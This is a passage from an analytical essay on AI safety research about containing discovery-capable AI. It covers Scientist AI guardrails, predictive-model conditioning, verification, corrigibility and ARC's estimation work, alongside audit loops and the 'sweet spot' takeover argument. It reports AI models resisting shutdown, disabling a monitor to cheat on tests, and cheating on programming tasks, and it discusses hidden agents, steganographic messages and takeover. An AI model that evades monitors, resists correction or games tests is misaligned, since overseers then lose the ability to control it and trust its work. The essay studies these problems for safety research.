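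A similar doubt applies to *C*. Very few random networks can look ahead in chess, yet training produced one that could, because looking ahead improved its play. Training could likewise make dangerous predictors much more common if something that improves predictions also makes a predictor dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training contains no direct signal favouring danger, so any such link would be accidental. They suggest testing whether the quantities that guide training can distinguish dangerous predictors from equally accurate ones, and searching for dangerous predictors in a narrow range of accuracy. The search could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

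Because the guardrail judges answers one at a time, it can miss risk that builds up across many of them. It measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of disaster. Suppose it releases any answer that raises the log-odds by less than 0.01. If 1,000 answers each added nearly that much, and the increases added up, the odds would grow by a factor of about e<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk would become about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that the whole sequence of answers would be safe if the predictor were ideal. Somebody would have to check that assumption for each use.

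LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be right about accuracy, but a laboratory also needs useful answers. It would lose any answers the guardrail withheld, and it couldn't improve the system by selecting versions that had worked in practice. LawZero also says that its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes, and a wrong prediction about a new drug could easily be an honest mistake.

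The safety case reports no experiments and leaves open how to convert ordinary text into the required form, in which every claim is either a fact or something that somebody said. The earlier proposal notes that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can make a major discovery.

LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's activations while it read one sentence, either by switching some off or by adding random noise, then asked the model to identify the sentence. All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used the first kind in training and sometimes add the second during use,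 so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained or used without any clue in the text. This suggests that keeping a system ignorant of its situation may be hard, but the experiment doesn't test whether Scientist AI would work.

### Whether the goals have gone or moved

Scientist AI searches for theories, and the goal of the search is to explain fixed data. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the search therefore isn't aimed at effects in the outside world. But a laboratory also needs somebody to decide which questions to ask, which databases to consult and what to try when an idea fails. Barnett and Gillen think that in hard science these decisions require outcome-directed behaviour.

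Bengio and colleagues would leave such decisions to people or to a scaffold, which is code around the predictor that people can inspect. This moves the pursuit of goals to a place where it is easier to see. It works well if the scaffold follows a simple published procedure. But if choosing the next step takes skill that nobody can write down, the scaffold will need a trained component, whose aims will be as hard to inspect as any other network's. Bengio and colleagues say that better predictions should be such a component's only measure of success. They leave the design of a full agent to later work, and LawZero is now researching agentic extensions.

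When predictions are self-fulfilling, somebody must also choose an outcome. Suppose that if the system announces a 5 per cent chance that a bank will collapse, savers stay calm and the chance is 5 per cent. If it announces 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system aiming only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the less harmful one. Under the 2025 proposal, the system would predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 version, the scaffold chooses between the forecasts by a stated rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. That rule expresses a goal, but people have written it down and can change it.

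Users could turn the system into an agent much more directly by asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger and say that technical safeguards can't remove it without laws and international agreements. Yudkowsky's point about planners applies here, since a good enough description of what an agent would do is itself a plan. The laboratory could refuse to use the system this way, but it would have to protect the system from theft, and its competitors might not be so careful.

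A predictor might also contain an agent that nobody designed. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory containing a hidden goal takes longer to state, so it starts with a lower probability. They add that planning a takeover would use computation the theory needs for accurate predictions. The second reason is stronger, because the malign-prior argument describes deceptive programs that can be stated as briefly as honest ones.

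Bengio and colleagues also argue that if the evidence pointed to a hidden malicious agent, the system's explanations should include it and the guardrail should count the harm it might do. That protects against an agent that the system has theorized about, but an agent in the network's parameters might not appear in any explanation. They accept that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, but argue that an agent hidden this way would still have to distort many answers to do serious harm. This argument again assumes that coordinated mistakes are rare.

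### Predicting researchers who don't exist

Scientist AI is designed to avoid predicting what people would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) explores how developers might use that ability safely. A laboratory could give a base model the opening of a document that would exist only if good researchers had worked on a problem for a long time, such as the title page of a 2045 review article called "How we cured the disease". The model would then predict the rest.

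A model couldn't have memorised an article about a discovery nobody has made, so it could write a correct one only by working out, while in use, what the researchers would have discovered. Yudkowsky has argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can easily choose two large primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor it. Similarly, a model that accurately predicts how a scientist plans a series of experiments has to work out the plan, whatever the model is called.

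The design moves the reasoning that pursues goals into an imaginary researcher. The model needn't share the researcher's goals, but that reasoning still takes place. Bengio and colleagues worry that the model will also add goals the prompt never mentioned, because it may infer that a certain kind of person would have them.

Hubinger and colleagues worried about who the imaginary author would be. Suppose the model thinks that AI systems will write 10 per cent of research articles in 2045, and that such an article is 50 times as likely to contain a cure as one by a human. Once the prompt says that the article contains a cure, the chance that its author is an AI becomes

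0.1 × 50 / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 85 per cent

If the model predicted that many of those AI systems would have harmful aims, the article it generates might serve those aims. This problem gets worse as the laboratory asks for more impressive discoveries.

The laboratory could ask instead for an article from a world in which people had stopped developing AI years earlier. The model might assign such a world a very low probability if its training data described recent AI systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that when a question flatly contradicts what a system has learned, the requested probability is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, and a hidden agent could choose whichever answer suited it. The laboratory would therefore have to describe a world that was safer than ours but still plausible.

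### Reading knowledge out of a trained network

In 2020 Hubinger described what he called microscope AI, in which developers would train a network to predict, then study its insides to learn what it had discovered. People would use that knowledge themselves, without asking the network for answers or putting it to work. The researchers who built FunSearch did something similar on a small scale when they learned from a program it had found.

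In this design, the system gains new understanding during training, as Scientist AI does, but people do all the planning and acting. This keeps goal pursuit out of the system's use more completely than the other designs do. The network might still learn to plan during training, so that risk remains. People also become the bottleneck, because they have to understand an idea before they can use it.

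The best-known test used AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its activations that corresponded to ideas about chess. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn the idea from example positions, and if records of human games didn't already explain it well. They then gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these ideas, let them study AlphaZero's solutions to some, and tested them on new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles.

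Four people are a small sample, and practice with this kind of puzzle may explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without anyone stating the ideas in words. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn ideas that a machine developed without human teaching. But AlphaZero learned to win, so it isn't the pure predictor Hubinger had in mind.

Researchers have since tried the same approach in medicine. In January 2026 two companies, Goodfire and Prima Mente, reported candidate biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, meaning measurable signs that might help detect it. They studied a model trained on DNA fragments that circulate in the blood, and found that fragment lengths helped it recognise the disease. This is close to what the laboratory wants, since people can measure fragment lengths without the model. But a sign of a disease may not be a cause of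 it, and finding a treatment would take further experiments.

In both cases the researchers had a way to check what they extracted. The grandmasters' answers could be compared with AlphaZero's own moves, which were reliable, and doctors can diagnose Alzheimer's disease by other means. Extraction has therefore produced knowledge that people didn't have, but it isn't clear that it has produced any they couldn't already check. If a network contained an idea about an unexplained disease, extracting it would give the laboratory a hypothesis to test.

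The method may also miss the most valuable ideas, because Schut and colleagues discarded any idea that another network couldn't learn from examples, and an important idea may be hard to teach. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to have a similar limit. They expect some of its most accurate answers to be hard to put into words, just as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain the judgement.

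## What would make containment and discovery compatible

Benson-Tilsen left one way out of his dilemma: a training or search program that is visibly safe and still finds the understanding that matters. A laboratory could turn his description of it into five requirements and check any proposal against them:

1. The designers can write down the whole procedure before it runs, including how it trains networks and chooses between them.
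2. The procedure would produce the same outputs if those outputs had different effects on the outside world.
3. Nothing the procedure finds changes how it searches.
4. People can tell whether a result is good without trusting whatever produced it.
5. The designers can point to the step that produces new understanding, and that understanding also works on problems other than the one that prompted it.

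The requirement about effects applies Kenton and colleagues' test for agency to the whole system and its training. The table applies most of the listed requirements to designs from earlier sections.

| Design | Same outputs whatever their effects outside? | Search stays fixed? | Result checkable? | Understanding that transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Yes, during a run | Yes | Yes, by a scoring program | Very little, until people read its programs |
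| TTT-Discover | Yes, during a run | No, the model keeps training | Yes, by a scoring program | Untested |
| Scientist AI | Yes, if built as planned | No, its theories guide further training | Only partly | Nobody has shown this yet |
| General-purpose models of 2026 | No | Not during training | Yes, in mathematics | Some signs of it |

It is hard to require a program to understand its ideas while also forbidding it to improve itself. By Benson-Tilsen's standard, a program understands an idea only if it can use the idea elsewhere, but a program that uses its ideas to search better is improving itself. The laboratory could get around this by ending the run, having people check what the program found, and writing the idea into the next version, as FunSearch's researchers did with the symmetry they noticed. The search would stay fixed during each run, but progress would have to wait until people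 understood each idea.

### Answers that people can check

If people can check an answer, they don't have to trust whatever found it. In mathematics, checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much quicker way to check the result. The checker picks a random list of a thousand 0s and 1s, multiplies it through the two original grids and through the claimed answer, and compares the results. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so it passes 20 rounds with new random lists less than once in a million. This holds even if a hostile program chose the answer, because the program couldn't predict the lists.

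Drug trials offer no such guarantee. Suppose 300 randomly chosen patients take a new drug for a year and none is harmed. If the drug harmed 1 per cent of patients within a year, the chance of this result would be only about 5 per cent (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). But a drug that caused harm only in the second year would always pass the trial. Choosing patients at random doesn't account for every way a drug can do harm, whereas Freivalds's random lists work against every possible wrong answer.

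The laboratory needs a theory of which claims about the world people can break into parts that a proof or an experiment can test. The theory would have to limit the total error even when the answer comes from a system that is trying to deceive. It would also have to limit what other information an answer can carry. For example, if the staff release only the fact that a theorem is true and keep the proof inside, the system can't use its choice of proof to hide a message.

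Proof checkers such as Lean already provide most of this for mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for biology. Other AI systems could help people with checking, but that help has limits too. The executive director of the Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain how neural networks behave, writes in *Returning to ARC* that even optimists usually expect such methods to fail eventually. At that point, people relying on untrustworthy advice would no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody pointed it out.

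A good theory of how to check an AI system's answers would defeat the argument that a system that can make discoveries is unsafe because training can't settle its aims. Those aims would matter much less if only good answers could leave containment. People would still have to decide which questions are safe to ask.

### Concepts that survive a discovery

When people can't check a system's answers, they have to rely on its goals, but a discovery may change the terms in which those goals are stated. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent can be sure that its concept can be translated into another agent's terms.

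Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about a pair of observations, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a container of gas. The first agent's concept must explain everything the observations have in common, so that once you know the concept, seeing one observation doesn't help you predict the other. It must also be possible to work the concept out from either observation alone. Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any other agent that can explain the connection between the observations must then have enough information to work out the temperature.

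They also prove that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. The second agent might use either the first or the second observation as its concept, so each observation alone must be enough to reveal the first agent's concept.

This helps explain why the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees survives the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules. It also shows what goes wrong with the goal of making patients "clear", which met both conditions perfectly as long as symptoms and test results always agreed. Suppose the system discovers that half of all patients have symptoms, but that 5% of patients have symptoms without the misfolded protein and another 5% have the protein without symptoms. Someone who knows only a patient's symptoms now has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient has the protein, up from zero.

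The theorem no longer guarantees a translation, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and this discovery changes those predictions. But the laboratory could have the system keep checking whether the terms of its goal still met the conditions, and stop to ask the staff when they didn't. Somebody would first have to find the relevant concepts inside a large network. Sam Eisenstat's related theory of how minds form concepts, introduced in *Condensation*, could help with this.

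If such an alarm worked, it would weaken Benson-Tilsen's argument that a mind can't absorb much new understanding without its values changing, because the system would absorb the discovery about folding and leave the staff to decide what "clear" should now mean.

### Accepting correction

That arrangement works only if the system accepts the staff's decision, a property AI researchers call corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the conditions for it that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

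One approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that an order to stop gives it useful information. Suppose it thinks a treatment has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a doctor who judges correctly nine times out of ten is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 5, so the agent defers. If a discovery then makes it 95 per cent sure that the treatment is good, going ahead is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so it no longer defers.

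*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this kind of deference breaks down if the agent is overconfident or the person's decisions are not rational enough. The example shows a further problem for discovery, since the agent may be justified in its confidence when it stops deferring, having come to understand the disease better than the doctor does. The paper describes how to design an agent that stays indifferent to whether it is corrected as an unsolved problem.

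*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a more promising answer. Many partly learned goals give an agent a reason to avoid further training, because the agent is less likely to achieve its present goal if somebody changes that goal. Hudson's method turns almost any such goal into one that lets the agent accept changes.

In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and passes a square where it may receive a request to shut down. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks these requests. Suppose reaching the target earns a reward of 10, the detour reduces the reward by 1, and a request comes half the time. Hudson lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. The agent gets its reward when it chooses an action, before the outcome occurs. The reward is the action's expected value under the original goal if the agent refused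 all requests, plus a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting requests.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refusing requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accepting requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown because it cares only about the immediate reward and has no reason to protect its future. Hudson proves that the agent performs as well with the new goal as with the old one until a request arrives, if the original goal assigns no value to its own survival and the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

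This weakens the argument that outcome-directed discovery is dangerous. Some part of the system still has to predict which actions will lead to the target, so the system can reason about outcomes as well as before, but the agent gains nothing by resisting correction.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When they were told to pass the tests and how to disable the monitor, but were not given the new goal, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the new goal they did so 1 per cent of the time, but they still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases. A corrigible system can therefore behave badly until someone corrects it, and the correction may come too late. Hudson has yet to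 train a language model on the new goal. Such training would also be a drawback in a partly trained system, because the agent has to ignore some corrections to learn what happens when it refuses them.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead scores an agent separately on five things, in strict order of priority: deference, keeping its off-switch working, honesty, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The paper proves that the agent is corrigible in a simple game with an off-switch. It also proves an upper limit on the chance of failure over longer periods when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. The strict order could be awkward in practice, because even a tiny difference in a higher-priority score outweighs the whole task. If the scores for irreversible effects were slightly noisy, the agent might choose between two experiments based on that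 noise rather than on which was more informative.

Thorstad doubts that deference is so hard to achieve. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent can similarly prefer to keep working and prefer to stop once somebody asks. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of 13 models avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time to finish a list of problems. When instructed to allow shutdown, two of them avoided it only 0 and 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still did so 72 per cent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, which suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. But none of these models had just made a discovery that gave it a good reason to think the staff were wrong.

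Thorstad also warns that some remedies make agents less useful. One is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they won't resist being stopped early. In a small game where pressing a button gives an agent time to collect more coins, such an agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it would gain. A research agent trained this way would be as willing to end a promising search as to extend it. The laboratory could avoid most of this problem by having staff decide how long each search runs.

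The system must also remain deferential as it develops new ideas. Benson-Tilsen's *Ah Motiva 2* includes new ways of thinking among these, as well as new inventions. Suppressing a new way of thinking doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever suppresses it must understand it well enough to recognise it in disguise. Hudson's design is less vulnerable to this problem because "accept requests sent through this channel" is a simpler term than "healthy". But a system could discover ways to influence the people who send the requests, and the design doesn't prevent it from doing so as a side effect of other plans.

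### Predicting when agency will appear

The staff would need corrigibility less if they could tell during training that an agent was about to form. To do that, they would need a quantity, calculated from the network's parameters, that changed before the network's behaviour did. Testing behaviour isn't enough, because if a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it.

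The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has the most developed programme in this direction. Its researchers want to watch a network throughout training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use this record to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe. Developers could then train the network to lower that estimate. They would have to watch the training because it might be impossible to work out how a finished network operates from its parameters alone.

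ARC wants these estimates to avoid assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose someone wants to estimate how many of the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 at random and find that 520 do. An ordinary survey would put the total at 52 per cent. ARC's method starts from a reason to expect an even split and uses the 1,000 results only to correct for those particular numbers, which gives 50.000002 per cent. The same caution would help with a network that behaved well only when it recognised a test, because its good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaved otherwise.

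ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random parameters more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are much harder, and its researchers say they don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate. They have also spent little time on real-world data. According to *Returning to ARC*, the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which ARC's director thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

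Even if ARC succeeds completely, its methods might not predict agency, because they are meant to estimate catastrophic behaviour. A more direct test could use Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agents. Their plans appeared just as their play improved, which is too late for a warning. Researchers could train many such networks, look for changes that reliably precede planning, and check whether the same changes precede it in networks trained on other tasks.

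A reliable warning would address the worry that a broad search for understanding may produce an agent without anyone noticing. But it wouldn't show that a network can make discoveries while remaining inert. If the alarm went off every time a network was about to discover something important, that would be strong evidence that it can't.

### Working without inertness

A laboratory might not need any of these insights if it could notice bad aims and correct them in time. In 2025 Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposed making this the main plan for early systems with the abilities of human experts. Under this plan, developers start with a base model, train it to be helpful and honest, and audit it several times during training. If an audit finds signs of bad aims, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and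 repeat the process if something goes wrong.

The audits would include tests of behaviour, searches of the model's internal activity and attempts to draw out other personalities. According to the proposal, no single method is reliable enough, but about half a dozen good ones should catch any dangerous model at this level of ability. Its main evidence is that thorough testing might have caught essentially every naturally occurring case of misalignment researchers had seen. Anthropic had also used the loop on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7. Audits found that they cheated on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed this.

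Repeating the loop can make its audits less reliable, because developers who keep changing a model until it passes may select one that is good at passing. Suppose aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass 1 per cent of the time. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, that chance rises to about 50 per cent, and the laboratory will need about 50 attempts on average to get a pass. A laboratory should therefore trust a passing model much less if dozens of earlier attempts failed. According to the proposal, its assumptions are also likely to fail once systems become much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

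Discovery also makes audits harder. Carlsmith points out that developers can't test how a system would behave if somebody had really cured cancer, because nobody has. They also can't safely test whether it would seize control if given a real chance. He calls the task "generalization without room for mistakes", but adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing. Developers can also test an AI system in far more situations than anyone could test a human employee.

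The laboratory could partly fill this gap with the test proposed in *Unlearning as Ablation*. Staff would remove a disease mechanism from a system's knowledge, then audit the system's aims before and after it rediscovers the mechanism. If its aims stayed the same across many such rediscoveries, that would be the most direct evidence available against value drift. The results might not carry over to a discovery that went much further beyond what the system knew.

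The case for doing without inertness is strongest if a system can be useful before it is able to take over. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls this range of ability a "sweet spot". Systems in this range could greatly improve safety research, while people's precautions would still prevent them from disempowering humanity. Better computer security and monitoring would widen the range, and the systems could help build both. With more capable systems, people would depend on the systems choosing not to take over, so the work done in the sweet spot would first have to make their motives trustworthy.

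A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky and Ngo's 2021 debate argued that there may be a range of ability in which an AI system could do alignment research better than people but couldn't transform the world. Yudkowsky thought that human researchers could usefully work on alignment but couldn't directly carry out a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to end the danger from AI. If so, alignment research takes less ability than a pivotal act. The participant conceded that the range might be so narrow that AI would cross it quickly.

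AI systems made mathematical discoveries in 2026, and the director of ARC judges that existing systems won't take over. This suggests that a system can be capable enough to make discoveries and still be safe to contain. Ability also isn't a single scale, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out. A narrow theorem prover, for example, needn't be able to hack a computer. But alignment research is a harder case than mathematics, because it requires understanding AI systems and how people control them, and nobody has a verifier for the answers.

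Sceptics reply that a system able to solve alignment would also be able to work out that its aims differ from its makers' and to ask why it should help. Defenders hope to get useful work even from a system that has worked this out, by supervising it closely, or else to align a system only slightly better than human experts, which may be much easier than aligning a vastly superhuman one. Carlsmith takes seriously the dangers that people may be unable to judge the work, that the system may sabotage it, and that a system able to do it may already be able to take over.

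How long developers can stay in the range depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at four times the ability at which it becomes useful. If ability doubles every six months, developers have a year in the range. If AI speeds up its own development so that ability doubles every month, they have two months. They could stay longer by agreeing to stop making systems more capable, but a company that stopped alone might lose its lead. *Returning to ARC* predicts that even a good effort to buy time would probably gain months or years rather than decades, and that people would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats.
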